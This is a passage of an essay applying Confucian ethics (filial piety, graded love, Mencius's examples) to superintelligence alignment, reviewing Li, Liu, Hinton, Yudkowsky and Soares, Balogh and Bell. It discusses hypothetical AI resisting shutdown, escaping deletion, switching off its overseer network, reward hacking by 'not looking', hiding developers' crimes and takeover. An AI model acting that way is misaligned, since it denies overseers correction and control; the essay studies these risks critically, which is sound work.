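This combined version omits the no-hurting override, which protected individuals. The new principle protects the benefit of humanity instead, and a powerful agent might decide that harming some people would benefit humanity. Liu raises this objection to a law that Asimov later added and ranked above the others, which forbids robots to harm humanity. She points out that humanity is an abstract notion and that people have used it to justify eugenics and ethnic cleansing. She was not writing about Li, but his first principle has the same weakness unless the rules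 under it forbid harming individuals, and he does not say whether they would.

Li's two main claims are also in tension. If humans have no special essence, it is unclear why a machine far more capable than they are should put them first. Li answers that people develop AI to serve their own purposes. This gives developers a good reason to build in the principle of putting humans first, but it gives the machine no reason to keep that principle. That may not matter while the training holds, but it would if a superintelligence examined its own aims and could change them.

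### Where humans would stand in a machine's graded love

The three grades of Confucian love come from *Mencius* 7A45, where the noble person cherishes things, is humane to the people and reserves affection for his family. Li explains that each grade includes the ones below it, because caring about people requires the capacity for gentleness, and affection for family requires the capacity to care. Cherishing things is therefore the easiest grade and the least anyone owes. Li adds that the word for cherishing also implies using things prudently.

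Li uses graded love to work out how humans should treat AI. He retells a 2007 *Washington Post* story about a US Army officer who called off a test of a mine-clearing robot. The robot kept crawling as it lost its legs one by one, and the officer declared the test inhumane. Li says that for a follower of Kant, an advanced AI is either a moral being with the same standing as every other or outside morality altogether. Confucians can be more flexible because they recognize different degrees of moral attainment. Li thinks people should treat AI systems with at least the gentleness they owe to things. He thinks the ones that make moral decisions are candidates for the humaneness owed to people, though not as full equals.

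Graded love always starts from the one who loves, so a superintelligence that had learned it would need to place humans somewhere on this scale. This is an inference from Li's chapter, and he does not ask where the machine would place them.

Humans would do best if the machine counted them as family. The obvious argument for this is that they made the machine and it owes them filial piety, though it might feel closer to its own copies and successors. Being counted as "people" would be worse for humans than it sounds, because Mencius's term in this passage is *min*, the common people whom a ruler governs. A machine that put humans in this grade might look after them without giving them any say. Humans would probably qualify as people by Li's own test, since they make moral decisions. But if humans may care for an AI without treating it as a full equal because its moral attainment is lower,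 a machine with higher moral attainment could justify treating humans the same way.

The lowest grade would be tolerable in some ways. In 1A3 Mencius advises a king to keep fine-meshed nets out of the ponds, so that there will be more fish and turtles than anyone can eat. He gives this advice for the sake of the people who eat the fish, but a superintelligence that cherished humans as Mencius cherished fish would at least keep them plentiful.

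A high place on the scale might not protect humans either, because compassion depends on what one happens to notice. In *Mencius* 1A7, King Xuan of Qi sees a man leading an ox to slaughter so that its blood can consecrate a new bell. The king cannot bear the animal's whimpering, which reminds him of an innocent man on his way to execution, and he orders the man to spare it. When asked whether to give up the ceremony, he refuses and tells them to use a sheep instead. His subjects conclude that he is stingy. Mencius disagrees, saying that the king spared the ox because he had seen it and had not seen the sheep. He adds that a noble person who has seen an animal alive cannot bear to watch it die, so he stays away from the kitchen.

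Mencius tells this story to encourage the king, arguing that someone who can pity an ox has enough compassion to be a true king and should extend the same kindness to his subjects. But the story also shows that a ruler can have this compassion for years without extending it. King Xuan's pity for the ox did not make him give up even the bell, and later in the conversation he admits that he has a great ambition, which Mencius correctly guesses is to conquer the other states.

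A machine that stopped whenever it perceived suffering could easily have the same fault. It might spare a patient in front of its camera but go on with a plan that ruined thousands of people it knew only as figures in a budget. Developers can at least test for this partiality by giving a system the same decision twice, once with a description of the victims and once with only their number, and checking whether its choice changes. Another problem is that a machine rewarded for stopping at the sight of suffering could earn the reward by learning not to look, much as Mencius's gentleman stays out of the kitchen.

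### Being humane and acting humane

All this assumes that a machine could have compassion. Liu thinks that robots cannot have the four sprouts, because those are innate human sentiments. She instead proposes "functional ethics", under which a robot qualifies as an artificial moral agent if Confucian moral codes govern its decisions. She acknowledges that Confucian ethics is about character, not following rules, and that one has to interpret the *Analects* liberally to get rules out of it. She derives seven rules, which the robot would learn to apply from a large collection of examples of virtuous conduct.

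| Virtue | What the robot must do |
|---|---|
| Loyalty | Fulfil its assigned role before anything else |
| Reciprocity | Avoid doing to people what they would least want, if it has other options |
| Trustworthiness | Speak and act in a trustworthy way |
| Righteousness | Assess each situation flexibly and decide what is most appropriate |
| Humility | Be humble in manner and speech |
| Respectfulness | Respect its task and the person it is talking to |
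| Humaneness | Help people to improve morally, unless this breaks the rules on loyalty or reciprocity, and refuse to help with evil |

Loyalty to a role comes first because Liu thinks AI could become extremely powerful and should have specific jobs, not a general licence to act. A care robot should not judge whether a patient's life is worth keeping. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a robot could divert it onto a track where it would kill one. Liu says the robot should pull the lever if its job is to drive the trolley, and leave it alone if it is passing by.

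If the same robot saw a child about to fall into a well, as in Mencius's example, the rule about its role would not require it to save the child. Neither would the rule about humaneness, which covers moral improvement and, as Liu explains it, applies when a person asks for help. The rule about assessing the situation might lead the robot to act. Liu would surely want it to save the child, but it is odd that a Confucian code leaves the rescue in the most famous Confucian example to the robot's discretion.

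Liu's robot waits for a request, which is an advantage over Li's first principle because the robot does not decide for itself what is good for people. Other parts of her scheme are harder to apply to a superintelligence. Developers could assign it a narrow job, but it would still be able to do virtually anything. Liu also allows that a robot whose designers gave it a suitable role and order of preferences might rank radical injustice as worse than physical harm and join an uprising against that injustice. An error in that order would be far more dangerous in a superintelligence than in a care robot.

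Several Confucian scholars doubt that functional ethics amounts to virtue. In *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, Di Toro (2026) objects to the idea, in Li's chapter, of giving a machine a heart. The Chinese word *xin*, often translated "heart-mind", covers thought, emotion and desire as well as the physical organ. She asks whether anyone can imagine virtues without a body, or empathy in a being that feels nothing. She also cites the philosopher Gan Chunsong, who thinks that joy and frustration are part of how people learn to be moral and that AI cannot have emotional intelligence. *Too Perfect to Be Like a Human?*, an article on AI in health care, draws on John Searle's Chinese Room argument that a program can produce all the right answers without understanding any of them. It concludes that emotional AI can at best simulate an emotional exchange, because it has neither authentic emotions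 nor a virtuous character.

Li himself has moved some way towards this view. In *A Fundamental Difference between Virtuous Humans and Virtuous Robotic AI Systems*, Li (2025) argues that robotic AI can exhibit virtue but is fundamentally different from virtuous people, and notes that developers design it for specific functions.

Kim thinks that whether a machine's feelings are real may matter less than people assume. Nobody can be certain what another human feels either, and a lonely old person with a robot companion wants warmth and care. Kim therefore cares more about whether people perceive the machine as caring. This is reasonable for a companion robot, because much of the good it does comes from how the person experiences it. It is much less reassuring about a superintelligence, which might be able to give people that experience while pursuing aims that harmed them.

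Mencius's example of the well suggests that people who want to be safe from a superintelligence need to know what its good conduct depends on. Each of the three motives he rules out would have led to the same rescue. But someone who wanted the parents' favour would leave an orphan to drown, someone who wanted a good name would do nothing without witnesses, and someone who disliked the noise would ignore a quiet child. Compassion is more valuable because it still works when circumstances change. If a superintelligence helped people reliably, whether or not anyone was watching and whether or not it gained anything, they would be safe even if it felt nothing, though a Confucian could still deny that it was humane. Feeling alone doesn't ensure good treatment either, since King Xuan felt real compassion and the sheep still died.

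Researchers can study this kind of reliability in current systems without settling whether machines feel. They can remove one incentive at a time and see whether the system still helps. They cannot remove every incentive, though, because a system that can take the prospect of retraining into account always has some reason to behave well.

### Whether "Confucian AI" is an oxymoron

Bongrae Seok's *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* (2024), published in the *Journal of Confucian Philosophy and Culture* a year before Kim's paper appeared there, asks whether "Confucian AI" is an oxymoron. The argument that it is starts from *Analects* 2.12, where Confucius says that the noble person is not a vessel, meaning a tool with one limited use. If virtue is not a mechanical skill, a machine programmed to behave virtuously is still a vessel. Seok also cites the philosopher Sor-hoon Tan, who argues that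 AI lacks human relationships, and that when it takes over everyday interactions, people lose the relationships in which Confucians expect them to become good.

Seok thinks this counts only against building moral machines by having programmers write general rules for the machine to apply. Confucians would instead assign a system a role, such as friend, adviser or companion, train it to recognize the duties of that role, and let its dispositions develop as it dealt with particular people. He draws on Qin Zhu and colleagues, who define a morally competent robot as one that fulfills the responsibilities of its assigned roles well. He also draws on Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler, who would give robots role obligations instead of rights, because rights set humans and machines against each other while roles encourage teamwork.

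His answer succeeds partly because of how he defines "Confucian AI". He uses the term both for a system that exemplifies virtues such as care within relationships and for a method of building ethical AI. The method is clearly possible, but whether it would produce a Confucian moral agent depends on whether a machine can have a heart-mind. Seok leaves open whether the heart-mind is computational. He concedes that perfecting these virtues in a machine would be very difficult, as it is for people.

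The vessel objection is weaker against a superintelligence than against a care robot, because a superintelligence would not have one limited use. Liu's safety measure, which ties each machine to a role, makes the machine more like a vessel. Developers may have to choose between a machine with the breadth of a noble person and one whose job is narrow enough for people to supervise. At present, the narrower machine looks much safer.

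### How Confucian the rule is

Li's first principle, that AI must benefit humanity above all, does not need Confucian premises. Taken only as an instruction, it is a safety constraint in Confucian language. The philosopher Michael Prinzing makes a very similar proposal without Confucian premises, which is to instruct a superintelligence to love humanity. He hopes this would prevent a machine from achieving its goal in a way that nobody wanted. Asimov's laws and "first, do no harm" also have sources outside Confucianism, in science fiction and Western medicine.

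It may even fit the rival school of Mozi better. His followers held that people should care for everyone alike and judge policies by their effect on general welfare. In 3B9 Mencius attacks this impartial care because it leaves no special place for one's own father. A machine that aims to benefit humanity as a whole has no grades of love among people, and Mozi would probably have approved of it.

A Confucian could reply that putting humans before other things is itself a form of graded love, and cite *Analects* 10, where Confucius comes home to find the stables burned down, asks whether anyone was hurt and does not ask about the horses. But Confucius was a human asking about other humans. Graded love begins with one's own kin and extends outwards, whereas Li's machine would have to put another kind of being ahead of its own from the beginning. This is closer to what a minister owes a ruler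 than to how Mencius thought love grows, though this minister would be much stronger than the ruler.

The more Confucian parts of Li's proposal go beyond installing a principle in the machine. Li expects people to treat AI with care as well as receive its service, so both sides have duties. Developing Confucian virtues also requires practice with other people, which an installed principle would not provide, and Li does not work out what such practice would be for a machine. He calls any AI ethics at this stage tentative and expects a Confucian one to develop as people gain experience with AI. They would have to gain most of that experience from weaker systems, which they can still correct.

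## Filial piety as a reason for machines to care for humans

Li's machine would put humanity first because its developers told it to. Filial piety could give it a reason of its own, since in Confucian ethics children owe their parents respect and care even when the parents are weak and no longer useful. Nicolas Berggruen, chairman and co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, proposes this in *How Do You Plan To Raise Your Super-intelligent Child?*, a short essay for a publication that the institute ran with *The Washington Post*.

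Berggruen expects humans and AI to evolve together, each putting selective pressure on the other, and perhaps to merge into a hybrid species. He therefore thinks it is misleading to ask whether superintelligent machines will be servants or masters, because the question treats humans and AI as separate. For this evolution to benefit both, he suggests that people think of AIs as their children, who inherit human culture with its prejudices and its generosity. He fears an "Oedipal" AI that kills its parents. A filial AI would feel attached to humans even if it could sustain itself without them, and would turn to them at least occasionally for guidance. This loyalty would have to hold towards the species as a whole, as well as between one child and her parents.

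The essay gives no method for instilling filial piety, so it offers a hope more than a design. It also says that the machines will eventually "succeed us", which is compatible with filial piety because children normally outlive their parents and the classics include duties to dead parents. *紀孝行*, the chapter on filial conduct in the *Classic of Filial Piety*, lists five services a son owes: reverence in daily life, pleasure in how he feeds his parents, anxiety when they are ill, grief when they die and solemnity in sacrificing to them. A machine could fulfil the last two after humans had died out. *Mencius* 4A26 calls having no descendants the worst way to be unfilial, but a machine might count its own successors as humanity's descendants. Anyone who trained a machine in filial piety would therefore have to teach it that a species, unlike a parent, has no natural lifespan.

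### Fed but not respected

Berggruen takes his account of filial piety from *Analects* 2.7, where Confucius complains that people now call a son filial if he keeps his parents fed. People feed their dogs and horses too, Confucius says, so feeding parents without reverence is no different from feeding animals. Some translators instead take the line to mean that dogs and horses also support people, by guarding and hauling, so a son who provides for his parents without reverence does no more than these animals do.

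On the first reading, Confucius describes a situation humans could easily face under a superintelligence, which might give them excellent food, medicine and entertainment and still regard them as pets. It would be hard to explain what was wrong with this in terms of welfare alone. Confucius would call it a failure because the machine would owe humans reverence as well as provisions.

The *Analects* describes some of what reverence requires in practice. Confucius says a son should serve his parents according to ritual (2.5), and that a man who does not change his father's ways for three years after his death can be called filial (1.11). The father's wishes keep some authority when he can no longer enforce them. A superintelligence with an equivalent reverence would consult people before changing their lives and give weight to their answer even when it was sure it knew better. Developers could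 test for something like this now by giving a system a plan that would clearly benefit its user but that the user has refused, and seeing whether the system carries it out anyway.

A language model's respectful tone is almost no evidence of what it would do with power over the people it addresses. In *Analects* 2.8 Confucius says the hard part of filial piety is the expression on one's face, and that doing the work and serving the elders first is not enough. But developers can make a language model sound respectful with little effort.

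### When a filial child may disobey

The Confucian classics distinguish filial piety from obedience, though people often equate the two, which makes filial piety look like a form of control. In *Filial Piety in Relation to Reproof*, the fifteenth chapter of the *Classic of Filial Piety*, the disciple Zengzi asks whether a son who obeys his father's orders is filial. Confucius, indignant at the question, answers that obedience alone is not enough. He says that a father whose son will object to his conduct does not sink into wrongdoing, so a son must speak up when his father is about to do wrong, as a minister must with his ruler.

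Chapter 29 of the *Xunzi* goes further and says that the best people follow what is right rather than their father. It says a filial son refuses an order in three situations: when refusing would bring his parents safety instead of danger, when it would bring them honour instead of disgrace, and when obeying would mean behaving like a beast. A machine trained on this chapter could refuse to help a user build a weapon and could tell its developers that their plans were reckless.

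The same chapter could also justify a takeover, because the child decides what endangers the parents. A superintelligence might conclude that humans were endangering themselves by running their own governments. Other texts restrict the child more, such as *Analects* 4.18, which tells a son to remonstrate gently and, if his parents do not listen, to stay reverent and not go against them. The *Book of Rites* says he should feel no resentment even if they beat him until he bleeds. A machine would probably be safest if it objected openly, declined to take part in serious wrongdoing, and never worked against people behind their backs or by force. Developers would have to choose these rules deliberately, since the classics also support bolder ones.

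Filial piety is harder to apply to switching the machine off. In the *School Sayings of Confucius*, a later collection of stories about him, Zengzi damages some melon plants and his father beats him unconscious with a heavy stick. Zengzi later plays the zither to show his father that he is unhurt. Confucius is furious with Zengzi for submitting to the beating. He says that the sage-king Shun stood still when his father picked up a small stick but ran away when he picked up a large one, because letting his father kill him would have made his father a murderer. A machine that applied this lesson to itself would accept small corrections but escape from deletion, sincerely believing that it was acting for its makers' good. A filial machine that accepted being shut down would have to depart from the tradition on this point.

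Shun is also the best example in the classics of a child who becomes far more powerful than his parents. According to *Mencius* 5A2, his father set fire to a granary while Shun was on it, and later blocked up a well that Shun had been sent to dig. Shun escaped both times and held no grudge. In 7A35, a disciple asks what Shun would have done if his father had killed a man while Shun was emperor. Mencius answers that Shun would not have stopped the judge from arresting his father, but would have thrown away the empire like a worn-out sandal and fled to the coast with his father on his back. A superintelligence that valued humans that far above its own power would be very safe.

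But this Shun also helps a murderer escape. In *Analects* 13.18, the Duke of She praises a man who testified that his own father had stolen a sheep, and Confucius replies that among his people fathers and sons cover up for each other. If a machine regarded the company that built it as its parent, it might hide the company's crimes. Berggruen's loyalty to the whole species would avoid this, but eight billion parents want incompatible things, and filial piety gives a child little help in choosing between them.

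### Whether care for parents could arise in a machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI researchers who think that superintelligence would very probably kill everyone, doubt that machines will feel any filial piety. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young care for their parents in only a few species. Care for parents is not universal even among primates, and it tends to occur where grown offspring stay with the family and help raise their siblings.

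One account traces filial piety in humans to several conditions. Because humans have large brains, their children needed long and intensive care. Living in groups helped people hunt, defend themselves and learn to use tools. The young could help with childcare before they reached their prime, and the old could still look after children and pass on what they knew. Someone who kept a parent alive therefore helped their own siblings and children survive, and cultures that encouraged this also did better. None of these conditions is likely to hold for an AI. It has no siblings who share its genes, and keeping humans alive would not provide its children with grandparents.

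This is a strong argument against expecting a superintelligence to develop filial care for humans simply because they made it, but a much weaker one against the possibility of training it to care. Language models can write sonnets and proofs, though no ancestor of theirs evolved to do so. Confucians never assumed that filial feeling could be left to develop on its own either. Mencius thought that small children naturally love their parents (7A15), but Xunzi argued that a hungry son who lets his father eat first is acting against his nature and has learned to do so.

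Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument that an AI will acquire human preferences by learning from human writing. They expect its preferences to be connected to human ones only in a strange and indirect way. They compare this to natural selection, which "trained" humans to spread their genes and produced creatures who care about food, sex and friendship, and who use contraception. An AI that its developers rewarded for loving its parents might likewise end up caring about something that only accompanied filial love during training. It could understand perfectly what people meant by filial love and still pursue its own version. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine machines that keep people alive against their will, or that stop them from having children and make the last generation modestly comfortable. This resembles the care Confucius criticized, in which children feed their parents as they would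 feed dogs and horses.

The analogy is imperfect because developers have advantages over natural selection. They can choose their examples, look inside the system and correct the faults they find. But they still mostly reward what a system does, and different motives can produce the same conduct, as in Mencius's example of the well. For the reply to succeed, someone would have to show that a machine had learned the right motive. A patient who refuses life-prolonging treatment would make a good test case, since a machine that valued only the patient's survival would override the refusal. Someone would also have to show that the motive would last once the machine no longer needed humans and could change itself. Experiments on weaker systems can reveal something about the motive, but much less about whether it would last.

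### Hinton's machine mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, also thinks people should rely on family feeling, but with the AI as the parent instead of the child. In August 2025 he told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." As Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, he expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so he thinks people who plan to stay dominant over such machines will fail. He said the only model of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother and her baby.

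Hinton's argument explains why the maternal instinct might last. A superintelligence could rewrite its own code, so it would soon remove a rule it disliked. But a mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop, because she can foresee that the child might die. Hinton thinks AI mothers likewise would not want to get rid of their maternal instincts, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. The argument is a good reason to expect a mind to protect the aims it already has. It applies equally to a devoted child, so it doesn't favour mothers over filial children, and it also applies to an AI with bad aims. Hinton also said only that *most* of the machines would keep the instinct. If one powerful machine gave it up, the others would have to be able to stop it.

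Hinton did not know how to produce the instinct technically and wanted researchers to work on it, according to Entrepreneur. Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that he said in September 2026 that present systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal people give them. A month later, at a festival in Tenerife, he was still asking whether a protective disposition could survive in a system that changes its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

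The evolutionary objection also applies to Hinton's proposal, though less strongly. Care for the young is far more common in nature than care for parents, which suggests that it evolves more easily. But animal mothers generally care for offspring that carry their genes, and a machine shares no genes with people.

### An experiment with a mother and a child

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother, because it has to learn care from someone. He built a small simulated world in which a "mother" network teaches a "child" network to serve people who ask for water. The child has to respond within two steps, even though it also earns a reward for a competing task of its own. When it brings clean water, it receives a reward of 3 that represents thanks. Sometimes the water is poisoned and the child has to replace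 it.

Balogh proves that if the child's objective and inputs do not depend on what happens to the people, swapping the labels for harm and help does not change the behaviour it learns. This is consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's view that competence does not by itself produce care, although Balogh adds that the theorem does not rule out care arising from richer training, such as that of a language model.

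Penalizing harm was not enough either. If the penalty for harming someone is *c*, the child prefers harm once the reward for its own task exceeds 3 + *c*, so even a penalty of 1,000 fails when that reward exceeds 1,003. Balogh therefore uses a veto, which removes unacceptable actions before the child compares their rewards. The child learns which actions are acceptable from their effects on the people, and its own reward cannot alter this judgement. After the mother had left, networks with these protections went through 486 episodes without avoidable harm.

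The mother herself was less secure. In another version the child could switch her off, after which she could no longer interrupt its rewards. Balogh calculates how large the thanks must be, relative to the reward for the child's own task, to prevent this:

γ³*p* / (1 − γ + γ*p*)

Here *p* is the chance that someone asks for water at each step, and γ is how much the child values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. With *p* = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the ratio is about 0.82. Since the thanks are worth 3, the child does better by switching the mother off if its own task is worth more than about 3.7. When the task was worth 6, children trained by having their mistakes cut short often switched her off.

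This child would have troubled a Confucian because it had learned to look after thirsty strangers but not its mother, since nobody had included her among those it should care for. Care for particular people did not spread by itself. A child that learned to recognize Anna and Béla by name failed a newcomer, Cili, in a quarter to a third of cases. When Balogh made the network process everyone in the same way, the care transferred immediately to worlds of eight and twelve people. Mencius wanted love to begin with parents and extend outwards. In this small world, at least, that extension depended on how the network represented people.

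The system in the experiment is far from superintelligent. The experiment's guarantees cover a world simple enough to check exhaustively, and they assume that the child cannot tamper with the veto. Balogh has no general result on whether a child able to remove the veto would choose to keep it, which is the question Hinton most needs answered.

### Which member of the family

Humans would create a superintelligence, as parents create a child, but it would have a parent's power over them. In a Confucian family parents have authority over their children, so a filial machine would be subordinate to the people it served despite its greater power, and would have a duty to consult and persuade them. A maternal machine would have authority over humans, as a mother decides when her baby eats and where it lives. Hinton says the baby controls the mother, but it controls little beyond her attention.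 He has also said that the advantage of a mother over an assistant is that "you can't fire your mother", as TechCentral.ie reports. This will not reassure people who worry about being unable to remove a bad superintelligence. The same article calls the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care and self-sacrifice are feminine.

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's account of caregiving, in which a good caregiver supports the other person's growing autonomy without aiming at a fixed outcome. By this standard, a machine that did everything for people would be a bad mother even if it loved them. But humans might never catch up with a superintelligence the way children catch up with their mothers, and the mother metaphor gives no guidance on how to care for someone who never becomes an equal.

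Hinton overlooks another family relationship in which the more capable person serves the less capable one, that of a grown child and an aging parent. It fits humans and a superintelligence better than a mother and baby do, because the parents came first, they have settled views about how they want to live, and the child still owes them deference despite now understanding the world better. It also shows the danger, which is that grown children decide for themselves when to take away a parent's car keys and sometimes the bank account, though often for good reasons.

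*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) compares alignment to bringing up a child. It proposes starting with firm alignment, gradually reducing it as the AI develops, and negotiating the AI's goals with it instead of dictating them. Human parents can safely let go because most children grow up to be roughly as strong and as decent as everyone else, and because the police and courts can restrain those who don't. Neither condition would hold for a superintelligence. Confucian filial duties, unlike the firm alignment in this proposal, last for life. Mencius says Shun still yearned for his parents at fifty (5A1).

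The role of grown child seems a better design target than that of parent, because it leaves humans some authority and lets developers test whether a system defers when it thinks it knows better. Others would avoid family roles and make the machine a servant. But calling a superintelligence a child will not keep it from acting like a parent, because a role binds only someone who accepts it.

### Zhang Xiaoyu's civilization contract

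An old Chinese story suggests a way to get filial conduct without filial feeling. A man carries his elderly father into the mountains on a litter and abandons him there. The man's son, Yuan Gu, brings the litter home. When the man asks why he wants such an ill-omened thing, the boy says he will need it when his father is old. The man is frightened and brings the grandfather home.

Zhang Xiaoyu, a Chinese writer on technology and civilization, proposed a similar bargain between humans and machines in 2025 and called it a "civilization contract". A superintelligence may one day face a successor as far above it as it is above humans. If it destroys its makers, its successor could follow that example, so it spares them so that its successor will spare it. Zhang predicts that any sufficiently far-sighted machine would do this, whether or not its developers had managed to give it any affection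 for people.

The prediction requires the expected benefit of sparing humans to exceed the resources the machine gives up to do so. Suppose a machine controls 100 units of resources and must give up 1 unit to leave humans alone. It estimates a 50% chance that it will be replaced by a successor it cannot control, which will have 2,000 units. If the successor follows the machine's example, it will leave the machine the same 1% share, or 20 units. Suppose sparing humans raises the chance that the successor does this from 40% to 60%. The expected benefit is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2 units, which is more than the 1 unit given up, so the machine spares them.

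The numbers are invented, and modest changes to them reverse the decision.

| What changes | Chance of an uncontrollable successor | Difference made by sparing humans | Units left to the machine | Expected benefit | Spares humans at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 20 points | 20 | 2 | Yes |
| The machine can control most successors | 10% | 20 points | 20 | 0.4 | No |
| The successor mostly ignores its example | 50% | 5 points | 20 | 0.5 | No |
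| The successor is no richer than the machine | 50% | 20 points | 1 | 0.1 | No |
| There will be no successor | 0% | None | None | 0 | No |

Leaving humans a larger share would not change these decisions, because what the machine gives up and what it expects to gain would grow in the same proportion. A machine that cared much more about its survival than about resources would find the bargain more attractive, but it might then give humans only the minimum it wanted for itself and keep just a few of them alive.

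The man in the story already had a son and could not avoid growing old. A superintelligence would have more choice. If it feared what an uncontrollable successor would do, the obvious course would be not to build one, or to improve itself gradually while keeping its aims. If it knew how to make a successor that shared its aims, it would not need a contract. Zhang could answer that humans are building machines they may not be able to control, despite many warnings, because they fear falling behind one another. Rival machines might do the same. But if there were only one such machine, its only potential rivals would be those that humans might build, which would give it a motive to disarm humans or get rid of them.

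It is also unclear why the successor would copy its predecessor. By the time it had to choose, humans would already have been spared or destroyed, and its choice could not change that. It would care about how its own successor would treat it. The contract can still work if every machine spares its predecessor only when that predecessor kept the contract. Pensions work similarly, since workers support the retired because they expect the next generation to support them. But if every machine expects its successor to ignore the past, none gains by sparing its predecessor, and this arrangement is just as stable. Zhang needs to explain why machines would settle on the kinder arrangement. One reason might be that the successor reasons much as its predecessor does, so the predecessor can treat its own choice as evidence of what the successor will choose. However, this reason weakens as the gap between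 them grows, and the contract is supposed to hold across enormous gaps.

If machines do learn by example, the first superintelligence will already have the example of humans, who have driven all the other great apes into danger of extinction. The apes did not make humans, so a careful machine could distinguish the two cases, but it would need a motive to do so.

Under the contract, a machine that knew it would never have a successor would gain nothing by sparing its predecessor. The machine before it could work this out and would have no reason to spare its own predecessor either. If everyone knew how many machines there would be, the same reasoning would apply all the way back to the first machine, which would have no reason to spare humans. Uncertainty about the number prevents this, because a machine that thinks it may have a successor still has something to gain. But the laws of physics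 presumably limit how intelligent a machine can become, and one close to the limit would have little to fear from a successor. The contract would therefore give humans the least protection from the machines that are hardest to resist.

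## Daniel Bell and Wang Pei on keeping humans above machines

Berggruen, Hinton and Zhang Xiaoyu all expect machines to outgrow human control, and look for a reason why such machines would still treat people well. The political theorist Daniel A. Bell and the philosopher Wang Pei think people should never lose control of machines. In *Just Hierarchy* (2020), which draws mainly on Confucian ethics, they argue that machines should remain below humans and that a political authority should keep them there.

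Their chapter on machines is subtitled "On the Need for a Master-Slave Relation". In a later comment on *Angle Reviews Bell and Wang, Just Hierarchy*, a blog post by the philosopher Stephen Angle, Bell says that the metaphor is inexact and that "master-servant" might have done as well, but that the idea is old. Aristotle thought there would be no need for slaves if machines could do the work, and Marx complained that machines under capitalism enslave workers. Bell adds that he and Wang wrote the chapter because they worried that advanced AI could make humans its slaves or servants.

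### What makes a hierarchy just

Bell and Wang, in *In defence of hierarchy*, imagine a country called Equality, where people treat everyone as an equal whatever their age or position at work, and extend the same respect to animals and intelligent machines. They think attempts to build such a country end in disaster. Chen (2021), who reviewed the book, reports that their main example is China's Cultural Revolution. But they reject hierarchies of race, sex and caste, and want all citizens to have the same basic moral and legal status. They think which of the remaining hierarchies are just depends on the kind of relation. Bell summarized their answers in the Center on National Security's interview *Just Hierarchies in China and as Model for Other Nations* (2020).

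| Relation | When the hierarchy is just |
|---|---|
| Family members and lovers | The roles shift over time, as when the young grow old |
| Rulers and citizens | The rulers serve the people and have their trust |
| Strong and weak states | Both sides benefit |
| Humans and animals | Humans rank higher but refrain from cruelty |
| Humans and machines | The machines serve human interests and needs |

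In the first four relations the lower party gets something, if only freedom from cruelty, but machines get nothing. Bell and Wang think that what people owe an animal depends on its capacity to suffer and its relation to them, and they believe machines have no consciousness or feelings. They also argue that people make machines to use them, which is roughly the reason Li gives for putting humanity first.

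The argument from feelings is the stronger of the two. A couple might have a child because they need help on the farm, but that purpose would not settle what they owed the child. Likewise, if machines came to have feelings, people's purpose in building them for work would not settle what people owed them.

Bell's general account of authority could favour a superior machine. In the same interview, he says that authority is owed to someone who has a reasonable degree of rationality and compassion and is committed to self-improvement. He also credits Confucius with changing the meaning of *junzi*, the exemplary person, from someone of noble birth to someone of superior virtue and ability. A superintelligence would surpass any official in ability. If it were also compassionate, the case for rule by the able and virtuous would seem to support letting it rule.

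Bell and Wang could answer that a machine without feelings has no compassion and so lacks the virtue that justifies power. But this answer, like their argument that people owe machines nothing, depends on machines having no feelings. If a machine did have feelings, people would owe it moral concern, and it might also qualify for office.

### Who would keep machines in their place

Bell and Wang take their long-term ideal from Marx. In their account, which Zhu (2023) summarizes in *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, firms under capitalism compete by constantly improving their technology, and this eventually produces a large material surplus. The surplus makes possible what Marxists call higher communism, in which machines meet people's material needs and people are free to develop as they see fit. But machines might become capable enough to treat people as a resource.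 Bell and Wang expect AI to cause only ethical dilemmas in the short to medium term. In the long term, they say, a "strong and capable pro-human organization" must keep humans dominant.

Bell and Wang consider whether Silicon Valley companies or the Chinese Communist Party should lead in AI. They hope the party will win the race because it does not seek profit and professes to serve the people, whereas the companies seek profit and would probably fight any government that tried to regulate them. They want the party to begin by regulating research at home, as an example to others. *The Neo-Confucian Bluff*, a hostile review in First Things, quotes their statement that the party will also need to regulate AI research in the rest of the world, and concludes that, in their view, the people most fit to govern are simply those with the most power.

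Bell takes a more modest position in his comment to Angle, where he says the best outcome would be an enforceable international agreement that came from the bottom up. He and Wang turn to the party because they fear such an agreement may not be feasible, and they mean a party truly committed to higher communism. But Bell also says the gap between the ideal and the reality of China's political system has been growing, so by his own account the party may not have the commitment that would make it a good guardian.

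Bell and Wang's discussion of self-driving cars suggests another problem with relying on example. Some engineers would let each owner choose how their car behaves in a moral dilemma. Bell and Wang object that a considerate owner, whose car gave way to everyone, would lose out to reckless owners and become less considerate. They would therefore make deference (*rang*) the default in all cars, so that it is reciprocal. A country that restricted its own AI research while others raced ahead would be in the considerate owner's position. Their reasoning about cars therefore supports a rule that binds every country, which counts against their second-best plan.

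### Cars, carers and teachers

Bell (2026) returned to the subject of machines in April with *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*. He says that Confucians and communists both want to free people from material necessity. Once that is achieved, Confucians think the good life consists of humane and harmonious relations, beginning with the family, while communists think it consists of creative work. He applies both ideals to three technologies.

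Confucians would welcome self-driving cars because people could talk with loved ones instead of watching the road. Communists would welcome them if passengers used the time to write or paint, although Bell notes that driving can be creative too, for racing drivers for example.

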